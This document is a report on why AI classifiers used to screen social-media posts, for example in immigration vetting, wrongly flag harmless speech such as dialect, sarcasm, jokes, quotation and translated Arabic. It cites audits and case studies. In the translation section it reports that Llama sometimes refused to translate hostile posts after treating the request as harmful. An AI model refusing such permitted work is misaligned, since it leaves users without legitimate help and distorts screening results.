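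Commercial moderation tools can flag a harmless sentence because of whom it mentions. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit, found that "gay", "jews", "hindu" and "disabled" were among the words that contributed most to false positives.

Tests on threats are fewer and more artificial. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), ten models looked for employees who endangered an invented company. Eight tied on the final verdicts because each found both culprits and wrongly accused the same man, a phone scam victim. But at the first stage of sorting, those eight had false positive rates ranging from about 2% to 81%. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would have missed this difference.

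Paschalides and colleagues also tested whether five smaller models, in six set-ups, could distinguish threats from other kinds of hateful conduct, such as insults and dehumanising language. None scored above 0.54 out of 1, although all could usually identify the group a text referred to. The researchers advise checking such labels before using them to decide which threats to escalate.

### Human and model labels on the same German comments

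The TikTok study allows the most detailed comparison between people and models. Hakimi and colleagues collected 277,902 German comments, and a language model picked out 25,974 that were about immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. Three or six people read each of 1,200 comments, and one person read each of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 labelled the same 5,000. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares and rates of agreement.

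| Labeller | Share flagged | Share flagged of comments people passed | Share found of comments people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 27% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 37.3% | 24% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, no reasoning | 38.9% | 26% | 83% |

Every version flagged more comments than the people did. Splitting the question cut GPT-5.2's wrong flags almost in half, but it also made the model miss more of the comments people had flagged.

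The false positive rates depend heavily on which comments are in the sample. To get enough hostile comments, the researchers included extra ones that the one-question version of GPT-5.2 had flagged. Correcting for this lowers that version's false positive rate on harmless comments about immigration from 27% to about 19%. The rate falls to about 1.5% across all harmless comments in the collection, many of which were not about immigration. An agency could therefore truthfully advertise a 1.5% rate even though someone who often writes about immigration would face a rate closer to 19%.

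The errors also cluster in comments about border control. People flagged 33% of these 51 comments, while the four model versions flagged between 78% and 96%. The comments wrongly flagged by the one-question version included "Who caused this in 2015?" and "This border was protected before too". Neither calls for stricter borders, so a literal reading of the guidelines doesn't explain the flags. Hakimi and colleagues think that words about borders combined with a negative tone triggered the flags, whoever the target was. Removing the border-control comments barely changed the overall scores because there were so few, but border policy would be a common subject in a system that screens foreigners' posts.

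To check the human labels, an independent expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. If we treat the crowd's majority as correct, the expert wrongly flagged 6 of 82 harmless comments, or 7%. This is the closest the study has to a human baseline, and it looks lower than any model's rate, but with so few comments the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The expert and Qwen3.5 disagreed on 29 comments, 26 of which the model flagged and the expert did not.

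Models did better as a source of training labels. The researchers trained small classifiers on 3,800 human labels, 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels, and 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels. The two sets of 3,800 worked about equally well. The larger set produced better classifiers than the human labels in three of four cases, and cost $28 instead of $316. Classifiers trained on either source wrongly flagged roughly 14% to 19% of harmless test comments.

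However, classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. With human labels, classifiers made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. An agency that sends only low-confidence flags to a human reviewer would therefore miss more of the errors made by a classifier trained on model labels. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential for judging the results, even where models can take over the labelling.

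### Whether the same post gets the same answer twice

A model can do reasonably well on average and still treat the same post differently from one system, prompt or month to the next.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on 1.3 million sentences built from templates, which let them change only the group a sentence was about. Hostile sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 out of 1 on Mistral's moderation tool and 0.42 on OpenAI's. The cut-offs for a flag also differed, apparently 0.63 for Mistral's tool and 0.40 for OpenAI's, so OpenAI's would have flagged a sentence that scored 0.5 and Mistral's would not.

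Most systems gave plainly positive sentences average scores below 0.02. But Mistral's tool scored favourable sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02. People also disagree about whether praising a hateful group is hate speech, so neither score is simply a malfunction.

Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the systems no definition, so some of this disagreement comes from each company's own idea of hate. They also had no human labels, so they could show that the systems disagreed but not which was right. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that they were working on a comparison with human judgements. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Models can still disagree when they are given a definition. The four that Nikolaev and Mattheis tried flagged 195, 315, 519 and 587 of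 the same 200,000 documents, using the same British definition of extremism.

Even models of the same kind can differ in what they flag. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) shows that arbitrary choices during development change which texts a classifier flags, including some that people find obvious to classify. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that signals of the speaker's linguistic identity can change whether a model labels a text as hateful, though larger models were more consistent.

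Including a definition in the prompt can also affect the results. Paschalides and colleagues ran seven set-ups of smaller models on four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. With the definition, agreement with the human labels clearly improved in 8 of the 28 comparisons, clearly worsened in 8, and showed no clear change in 12. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. In one case 19% of answers changed, but the overall score moved by less than one point because the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the score would have missed the change.

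Advice on prompts doesn't transfer reliably either. Splitting the question in two helped GPT-5.2 on the German comments, but Paschalides and colleagues found no clear gain from a similar method for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna. Mazzoni and Failla found that adding past decisions to the prompt generally helped one model, but another often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling which ones to flag.

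There is less evidence on how consistently a model labels the same comment across repeated runs. Hakimi and colleagues had each model label each comment once, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which compares toxicity detectors, also reports a single run of each, so neither study shows how many labels would change on a second run. An agency could test this cheaply, since GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28.

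Updates are harder to control because a company that hosts a model can change it without changing its name. Paschalides and colleagues could record the exact version of each model they downloaded, but they warn that the name of a hosted model, such as GPT-6 Sol, doesn't guarantee a particular version. A test from March may therefore not describe the model that flagged the student in November. The agency can check for changes by keeping a fixed set of labelled posts, running the model on them on a schedule and after every known update, and listing each post whose answer has changed. The student's lawyer can ask for the model's version on the date of the flag and for the test closest to that date.

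### Human screeners and keyword lists also make mistakes

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that human judgement is also imperfect. In the TikTok study's pilot, all six crowdworkers read the same 200 comments. The strictest flagged 34% of them and the most lenient 15.5%. On comments about welfare and economic competition, one person flagged 65% and another 18%. If officers differ as much, an applicant's result depends on which officer reviews the file. A model at least applies the same prompt to everyone, and an agency can test it on thousands of posts before it affects anybody, which few agencies could do with each officer.

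Keyword lists also fall short. In the opioid study, even the best list missed most of the relevant tweets. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, found that language models trained for the task beat older methods, including those based on word counts.

None of this shows that a model makes fewer mistakes than an immigration officer. For a fair comparison, officers, a keyword list, the model, and officers assisted by the model would all have to judge the same randomly drawn posts, with the same definition and context. Officers would need their usual time per case, and a separate panel would have to set the reference labels without seeing anyone's answers. The comparison would also have to hold recall equal, since any screener can lower its false positives by flagging less. For example, one version of GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 15%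 of harmless comments and another flagged 27%, but the second also found more of the hostile ones.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for immigration, benefits or police screening. The TikTok study comes closest, but its crowdworkers supplied the reference labels, so there was no separate standard for scoring the crowdworkers themselves. They also weren't officers and made no decisions about the people who wrote the comments. An agency could run the comparison on its own old files by mixing posts that officers have already judged into a fresh random sample and having other officers label them blind.

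## Errors on slang, dialect, sarcasm and jokes

The student's post uses violent words for something harmless and explains the joke in the next sentence. Few posts in a random test sample do this. A classifier can have a low false positive rate because it correctly leaves thousands of posts about football and food unflagged, and still flag most jokes about blowing things up. The agency has to test the classifier on such jokes separately to find out how likely it is to flag hers.

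### Groups to score separately

Five groups of posts are especially likely to mislead a classifier, because their words resemble hostile speech and their meaning doesn't.

| Group | Invented example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and dialect | "You murdered that solo last night" | Takes praise for violence |
| Sarcasm | "Sure, burn the office down, that'll speed things up" | Takes the suggestion as sincere |
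| Jokes and exaggeration | "I'm going to blow up the registrar's office. Forty emails a day" | Takes the first sentence literally |
| Quotation, news and counter-speech | "Someone wrote 'burn it down' on the door. That's not OK" | Treats the quoted words as the writer's own |
| Reclaimed words | A gay student uses an anti-gay slur for himself and his friends | Treats it as an attack on gay people |

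An overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 harmless posts, 500 of them in a dialect that the classifier handles badly. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500 posts and 10% of the 500. That makes 95 + 50 = 145 wrong flags, or about 1.5% overall, far below the 10% rate for people who write in the dialect.

Each group also needs enough posts of its own. If a test includes only 150 jokes about violence and the classifier flags none of them, the tester can conclude only, by the rule of three, that it probably flags fewer than 2% of such jokes. The tester will usually have to collect extra posts for each group. People should sort the posts, because a model that fails to recognise a joke will also leave it out of the group of jokes, making the group's error rate look lower than it is.

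### Slang and dialect

Most of the research on dialect concerns African American English, also called African American Vernacular English. It has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026).

A phrase can be hostile in one community and friendly in another. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which may sound like an insult to white readers but often signals banter among African Americans. If outsiders label the training examples, the model learns their reading. If outsiders also label the test examples, a mistaken flag matches their label and counts as correct.

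Training data also contains few examples from which a model could learn the friendly meaning. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. The automatic filters that developers use to remove low-quality and toxic text disproportionately discard the dialect.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, and a 2022 finding that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested an older classifier that is still widely used and found that it scored text in the dialect 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English.

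Dorn and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test. They scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles County, posted between 2010 and 2014, for features of African American English, such as the double negative in "ain't got no car". They then drew a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them rich in these features. Three African Americans who spoke the dialect and nine people who did not labelled the emotions in the sample. For the dialect-heavy tweets, the researchers used only the three speakers' labels as the reference.

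All four of the stronger models wrongly labeled dialect-heavy tweets as angry more than twice as often as other tweets. SpanEmo, a popular trained classifier, made this error on 60% of the dialect-heavy tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made it less often overall, but its false positive rate on dialect-heavy tweets was 2.8 times as high for anger and 2.9 times as high for disgust.

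GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in dialect-heavy tweets. Latimer, a model built on GPT-4o-mini with further training on material such as community oral histories, missed it 3.5 times as often. Latimer's gaps for false anger and disgust were also somewhat smaller, so the extra training may have helped a little. Missing joy was a fairly rare error, since GPT-4o-mini did so in only about 9% of joyful tweets on average.

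Almost none of this shows in the overall scores. Averaged over all emotions, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.55 on the whole sample and 0.57 on dialect-heavy tweets, and recall was 0.70 and 0.69. On dialect-heavy tweets the model wrongly reported anger and disgust more often but joy less often, and these differences largely cancelled out in the averages. A buyer who compared only the averages would conclude that the model treated both kinds of writing equally.

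Swearing seems to explain part of the gap. Forms that include a swear word influenced the labels given by the models and the outsiders more than those given by the dialect's speakers. The models also agreed more with the outsiders than with the speakers on joy, anger and disgust.

The study is limited because its tweets are old, newer models have replaced GPT-4o-mini, and only one or two speakers labelled each dialect-heavy tweet. The speakers did agree well with one another on anger (kappa = 0.71). Expressing anger is also different from making a threat. But ICE holds a contract for a product whose seller advertises that it tracks "sentiment and emotion", and a tool with these errors would make a dialect speaker look angrier in her file than she was.

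Two studies from 2026 compare versions of the same message, so their results can't be explained by dialect speakers writing about angrier subjects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* started from 17,479 real tweets in that dialect. A model rewrote each tweet in standard English and then translated it back, so that the researchers could separate the effect of dialect from translation errors. They asked six models with published weights whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets that got the same label in the original and the back-translation, the standard English version got a different label in 13% of cases for Gemma 3 and 48% for Llama 3.1 70B. The label therefore often depended on how a person wrote, though these figures don't show which label was right or that the dialect version was always rated more negatively.

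*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, one of them written in dialect. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as rudeness and aggression, and all three gave the dialect versions higher ratings on negative traits. Most of the gaps were small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, but they generally grew when a model saw both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by about 52% on average. An agency that asks a model which of two applicants sounds more hostile may therefore get a more biased answer than one that has the model judge each applicant's posts separately.

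Neither study tested a frontier model from 2026, and newer models may do better. An agency can check this cheaply by having speakers of a dialect rewrite some of its test posts and counting how many of the model's answers change.

### Sarcasm and jokes

"Yeah, right" can express agreement or contempt. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase to show that readers often can't tell what a speaker means from the words alone. They may need to know who the speaker is, since a remark that would be alarming from a stranger can be a running joke from a friend. The audience, the earlier messages and the event behind the post matter too. For example, "Brilliant work, registrar" is a compliment on graduation day but a complaint after the office has lost 300 transcripts.

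Good models now recognise nearly all sarcasm that is clear from the text. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 inexpensive models on invented posts about academic research, including 500 sarcastic posts that an early ChatGPT model had misread. GPT-5 Mini recognised the sarcasm in 99% of those 500 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all of them, but Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised it in only 4%. An agency that runs a small model on its own machines to keep data private could therefore miss nearly all subtle sarcasm.

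The high scores partly reflect how Haman chose the posts. A post entered the test only if three leading models all agreed on its label, which removed the ambiguous cases. Haman presents the results as performance on clearly classifiable posts, but the cases that officials find difficult are mostly ambiguous.

Scores on text that people wrote for other purposes are much lower. *RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for detecting sarcasm on two sets of political arguments, one set of television dialogue and one set of tweets. On a measure that gives equal weight to success on sarcastic and sincere texts, GPT-4o averaged 0.68 out of 1 and a specialised neural network from 2021 averaged 0.73.

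People also find sarcasm hard, which limits what anyone can expect of a model. In *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), four people sorted lines from television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm, such as polite, deadpan and raging, or marked them as sincere. A fifth person then labelled the same lines, and their labels agreed substantially but far from perfectly with the group's (kappa 0.67). On a score that gives each type equal weight, the fifth person reached 0.67 and the best model, Gemini 2.5, reached 0.37.

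An agency doesn't need to tell polite sarcasm from deadpan, so those scores understate how well the models would do at screening. One error is more relevant to an agency. In a comedy scene, a character says, "Like you, you big liar!" The human label was "not sarcastic", because the line is playful. Every model called it obnoxious sarcasm, even with the preceding dialogue. The researchers blame the models' reliance on literal wording, which would also get the student's joke flagged.

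Sarcasm also varies between countries. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit comments from forums in Australia, Britain and India, had native speakers label them, and trained nine models on the labelled comments. The last column below shows how well a second native speaker agreed with the first on a sample of 50 texts.

| Variety of English | Average model score for sarcasm | Human agreement (kappa) |
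|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| British | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Indian | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The models did worst on Indian English, but the people labelling the texts disagreed most about Australian English. Difficulty in labelling therefore doesn't obviously explain the lower Indian score, although 50 texts are too few to settle this. The models had trouble with sarcasm in all three varieties, and even the best two averaged only 0.68 across them.

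None of these tests includes a frontier model from 2026, and current models probably do better. It is uncertain how much better they do on real posts, because GPT-6 Sol was much worse at judging hate speech in real posts than in examples that researchers had written. A model with a near-perfect score on invented sarcasm could likewise do worse on real sarcasm.

### Quotation, counter-speech and reclaimed words

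A person can repeat hostile words in order to report or reject them. Linguists distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and counter-speech, which argues against harmful content, often mentions the words it opposes. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that even language models that were recent in 2024 failed to make this distinction. As a result, they flagged counter-speech as hate speech or misinformation. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors.

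In Nikolaev and Mattheis's test, models also wrongly marked some news reports as extremist. A model could make the same mistake with a visa applicant who shares an article about an attack or quotes an attacker in order to condemn him.

A narrow label such as "praises a named attack" can prevent some of these errors, because the model has to determine what the writer thinks of the attack. A tester can check whether it does by putting each hostile sentence in three posts, one that endorses it, one that reports it and one that rejects it. Only the first should be flagged. If somebody shares an article without comment, the text doesn't show whether the person approves, so the model has no sound basis for a flag.

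Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the text lacks the necessary information about the writer. A sentence containing a slur may be friendly between members of a group but abusive from an outsider. Dorn and colleagues examined tweets containing the n-word, which people use in both ways. The word affected the emotion labels assigned by people outside the community more than those assigned by the dialect's speakers, and its effect on the models' labels fell in between. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that, without explicit guidance, language models judge text by whether it contains a slur, regardless of a community's relationship to the word.

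Telling the model the writer's race or sexuality might prevent some of these errors, but the state would then have to collect or guess those facts about everyone it screens. If it guessed wrong, the model would again misclassify a harmless post as an attack. For words that communities are known to reclaim, an agency would do better to require evidence in the post that the writer is attacking someone.

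### How much the remedies help

The obvious remedy is to show the model more of the conversation. Recent studies don't seem to have tested how much this helps by comparing a model's results on the same posts with and without their threads. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of context.

Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, gave two models 150 sarcastic texts each in American, Australian and Indian English. They compared a basic prompt with several others. One named the text's region, one let the model search the web for unfamiliar references, and one took it through five steps, including separating what the writer believes from what the writer pretends to believe. The table shows the share of these texts that the larger model, Gemma 3 12B, recognised as sarcastic.

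| Prompt | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Names the region | – | 72% | 61% |
| Allows web searches | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Five steps | 100% | 94% | 91% |

Naming the region in the prompt raised the score by only two points. Web searches helped a lot with Indian English, where the model often lacked background knowledge, but little with Australian English. The five steps helped most. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that always answered "sarcastic" would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the model would mislabel sincere posts as sarcastic under each prompt.

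Gao and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the emotion in a line with the emotion in the scene around it. The share of polite sarcasm that the model labelled correctly rose from 10% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 33% with this method, but the share of sincere lines it labelled correctly fell from 91% to 66%. That drop is a serious problem for an agency looking for threats, because a model that labels too many sincere lines as sarcastic will miss real threats.

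Telling a model to reason step by step can also make it perform worse. Zhou and colleagues report that a general instruction to reason in steps lowered GPT-4o's average score from 0.68 to 0.56, while a prompt built around contradictions raised it to 0.71. Their system, which splits the analysis among several specialised prompts, scored 0.75, and adding similar labelled examples brought it to 0.78. Most of the gain from the examples came on tweets, and they made no difference on television dialogue.

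A transcript leaves out sound, which is another form of context. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, tested a small open model on clips from English-language television, first with the transcript alone and then with the audio added. Adding the audio corrected 24 errors, nearly all of them sarcastic lines that the model had taken as sincere. It also created 13 new errors, 11 of them sincere lines that the model took as sarcastic. On Chinese stand-up comedy, the audio caused more errors than it fixed. If the student had laughed on camera, the recording might have helped the model recognise the joke, but an agency couldn't assume that adding sound would make the system more accurate overall.

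Instructions about dialect work better on people than on models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts 2019 research in which human labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried the equivalent with three models. Naming the dialect reduced the gaps between dialects for two of them when they rated one tweet at a time, but widened the gaps for two of them when they compared two versions side by side. Telling the models to be fair often helped, but the effect depended on the wording and varied between runs.

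Worked examples didn't do much either. When Dorn and colleagues gave models three labelled tweets and, in one version, explanations written by speakers of the dialect, overall scores changed by about one point at most. But these averages could hide a change in how often models wrongly detected anger, as they hid the original gap, so the result is weaker evidence against worked examples than it looks.

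Changing the model itself has shown clearer gains. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested activation steering, a method that adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. Steering raised agreement between the labels for the two versions of a post by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, which was more than prompting achieved. Even in the best results, about 14% of pairs got different labels. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so an agency that rents a model through a company's website or interface can't use it. Kondapally and colleagues instead retrained a model to give both versions the same ratings. This narrowed the gaps on some traits but widened them for aggression and rudeness when the model rated tweets one at a time. Those two traits matter most in a search for threats.

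A model can also answer "cannot tell". Singh and colleagues included a "needs context" option in all their prompts. With the basic prompt, Gemma failed to recognise the sarcasm in 61 Indian texts. It answered "needs context" on 43 of them (about 70%) and wrongly labelled the other 18 sincere. For Australian English, it answered "needs context" on only 9 of 45 failures (20%). Because every prompt included the option, the study cannot show how many of those answers would otherwise have been wrong. The option also does not catch cases in which the model is confident but wrong.

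The student's joke is easier to interpret than many of the posts in these tests because she explains it herself. The first check is whether the classifier received her whole post. If it did and still flagged her, the agency could instruct it to determine from the whole post what the writer says she will do, and then retest it. If the system stored only the sentence about blowing up the office, the best available answer is "cannot tell", and an analyst should then open the original post. That answer doesn't help the student if the agency counts it as a flag.

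Her lawyer can ask for a small test built around the post, with the full version, the cut version, a friend quoting her, and rewrites by speakers of several dialects. The test would also need a sincere threat in the same style, such as a post that complains about the transcript and then describes bringing a weapon to the office. If an instruction leads the classifier to clear both the joke and the real threat, it has only made the classifier flag fewer posts.

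## Errors in other languages and in translation

The student wrote her joke in English, but if she comes from Morocco, many of her other posts may be in Moroccan Arabic. An agency can screen those posts either by giving the original text to a model that handles Arabic or by translating the text into English and classifying the translation.

A model that classifies text in its original language may be inaccurate in that language, or accurate in its standard form but not in the dialect. An analyst who reads only English then can't check the flag without help. Translation gives the analyst something to read, but the English usually reads smoothly whichever meaning the translator picked, so the analyst gets no warning that another reading was possible.

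A translation can make a text milder or harsher, and a harsher translation once led to an arrest. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) gives the example of "¡Qué mierda de gente!", roughly "What shitty people!" in Spanish. The software translated it as "What bad people!", which hid some of the hostility and led to false negatives.

### A greeting translated as a threat

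In October 2017, a Palestinian man posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer at Beitar Ilit, the Israeli settlement in the occupied West Bank where he worked. His caption was Arabic for roughly "good morning", but Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him after concluding from the translation that he was planning an attack, according to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*.

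The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police acknowledged mistakenly arresting a man on suspicion of incitement and then releasing him, but would neither confirm nor deny the details in Haaretz.

The comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) contain outsiders' guesses about what had gone wrong. The caption was a single word, *yusabbihhum*, apparently short for a colloquial blessing that wishes people a good morning. Changing one letter gives "he will slaughter them", and dropping one gives a verb that can mean "hurt". Some dictionaries also list a rare sense of the original verb, "to attack by morning". One reader added that the greeting is probably more common in speech than in formal Arabic, so it may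 have been rare in the software's training data.

Comparing the Hebrew and English versions wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the same service produced both and made a similar error in each. An officer who spoke Arabic could have cleared the man in seconds. Machine translation has improved greatly since 2017, and a current model would probably recognise the greeting. But officials can still act on a translation without anyone reading the original, and some agencies now translate text before an analyst sees it, as ICE does with tips.

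### Translating first or classifying the original

Researchers at Meta and two universities compared the two options in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). They used human-labelled texts in 17 languages, including Amharic, Hindi, Tamil and Levantine Arabic, and measured how reliably each system ranked toxic texts above harmless ones.

Often no classifier has been trained on the same kind of text in the same language. In those cases, the best system that translated the text first beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. Where a closely matched classifier existed, translating first did better in only three of seven.

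Translation helped trained classifiers most when it was accurate and the language had plenty of text online. An agency therefore gains least from translation in the languages where it most needs help. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, was so weak at judging texts in lower-resource languages that translating them first improved its accuracy in six of seven. A classifier trained on English usually did even better with the same translations.

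The Meta study also found that a language model may refuse to translate toxic text. Safety training teaches models to decline some harmful requests, and Llama sometimes treated a request to translate a hostile post as one. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language, though it could make detection less accurate in lower-resource ones. An agency should record a refusal as a missing translation. Otherwise, its software may pass a threat as harmless, or take the refusal as a warning sign and flag someone who was only quoting abuse.

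The ranking scores don't show how many harmless posts a system would flag at a given threshold. The study also predates the leading models of 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for them. An agency can make the comparison itself by running the same labelled posts through both systems.

### Arabic and its dialects

A seller may list "Arabic" as one supported language, but its dialects differ in vocabulary and grammar. People often use dialects in conversation and on social media, and use Modern Standard Arabic mainly in formal writing and the news. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), researchers manually translated the same exam questions into five dialects and tested 19 open models on them. Scores varied substantially between dialects. The questions tested knowledge, so the results show a gap in understanding, not an error rate for flags.

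In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) report the most informative recent test of flags. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, four smaller models built for Arabic, and two trained classifiers then judged a test set of 1,347 comments. The table shows how often each system flagged comments that all three speakers had judged the same way.

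| System | Flagged when all three said "not sexist" | Flagged when all three said "sexist" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Arabic classifiers | 12–14% | 78–80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18–23% | 93% |
| Four models built for Arabic | 27–52% | – |

The middle column leaves out every comment on which the speakers disagreed, so it gives the false positive rate for only the most clearly harmless comments. Terra also caught more of the sexist comments, and part of its higher rate comes from flagging more overall. The rate is similar to the roughly 20% implied for GPT-6 Sol on English hate speech, but the tasks differ, so the two figures can't show whether Arabic speakers fare worse.

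Some results were much worse than the average for all three dialects. Fanar, one of the models built for Arabic, flagged 2.26 times as many Egyptian comments as the majority of speakers did. Even if it caught every sexist comment, it must have wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the comments that weren't sexist. An agency shouldn't assume that a model is good at Arabic just because its developers built it for Arabic.

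Of the 89 harmless comments that Terra wrongly flagged and both trained classifiers passed, 35 gave religious advice or advice about modesty. In one, an Egyptian commenter told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three Egyptian speakers had labelled it not sexist. The prompt contained the definition the speakers had used, so a mismatch in definitions doesn't explain the flag. Bazaid and Zubiaga say their data can't show whether Terra is biased towards flagging religious content or interprets gender norms differently from the speakers. An agency searching for extremism should include plenty of ordinary religious posts in its test, because similar errors there would mainly affect devout people.

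The study also found that Terra made hardly any more errors on the most dialectal quarter of the comments than on the quarter closest to standard Arabic. It did about equally well whether its instructions were in English or Arabic, whereas the smaller models usually did better with English instructions. These results suggest that a leading model can read these three dialects well enough that dialect itself causes few of its errors.

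A second test, *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), has 24,051 chatbot-style requests written and labelled by speakers of standard Arabic and five dialects. Four small language models averaged 0.70 to 0.74 out of 1 at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. A trained classifier scored 0.95 overall but 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic. The false positive rates below are calculated from its published accuracy and recall, and rounding makes each uncertain by about three percentage points.

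| Variety | Texts in the dataset | Safe texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 11,619 | about 5% |
| Syrian | 5,190 | about 6% |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | about 13% |

The classifier also scored 0.95 or more on Algerian and Palestinian Arabic, but it could have scored well there just by recognising the topic. All the safe texts in these two dialects came from the "adult content" category, and none of the unsafe ones did. A method that only counts words and letter sequences reached 0.93 on the whole test, which also suggests that many of the texts could be classified by vocabulary alone.

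The two studies rank the dialects differently. The trained classifier did worst on Moroccan Arabic, while Terra did best on Moroccan and worst on Egyptian. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither the mix of comments nor the strength of the dialect explained most of the Egyptian result. The Egyptian labellers may have applied a different standard. Whatever the cause, an agency can't use one system's results to predict which dialect another system will handle badly.

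### Why some languages have less to learn from

Models learn a language mostly from text on the web, and some languages have far more of it than others. *Translate, then Detect* compared languages using a large public collection that holds about 605 million documents in Russian, 58 million in Arabic, 5.5 million in Tamil and 280,000 in Amharic. Text in spoken dialects is even scarcer, because people rarely publish transcripts of their conversations.

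Labelled examples are also scarce. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) gathered public hate-speech datasets in 14 languages, with 360,494 texts in English but only 7,000 in Persian and 5,014 in Malay. They trained the model Llama 3 8B on one language at a time, on all 14 together, and on groups of languages that had improved one another's results in an earlier experiment. They scored each version out of 100, averaging its success on hateful texts and on other texts.

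| Language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | Trained on its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 93 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |

Rows are hard to compare because each language has its own dataset, and some datasets are easier than others. Comparisons within a row are fairer because the test texts are the same. Training on all the languages together improved results slightly for English but made them much worse for Persian, Bengali and Hindi. Two other models showed the same pattern. A single model advertised for 14 languages may therefore work less well for a Persian speaker than one trained only on Persian, even if its average score is good.

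Who labels the texts also matters. Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited labellers who lived in the right country, without asking where they came from. Some of the labels differed markedly from the rest, and one labeller turned out to be of another nationality. The researchers then required labellers to be citizens who were born in the country and still lived there. An agency that hires "Arabic speakers" to label Moroccan posts could make the same mistake without noticing.

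The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American digital rights group, found related problems when it studied how social media companies moderate Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It calls all four "low resource", meaning that little data exists for training accurate models. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Maghrebi Arabic, the group of North African dialects that includes Moroccan, has about 100 million, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). In *New CDT research report*, Thakur, the centre's research director, writes that inadequate datasets and a lack of diversity in the teams building the systems significantly affect accuracy for these dialects.

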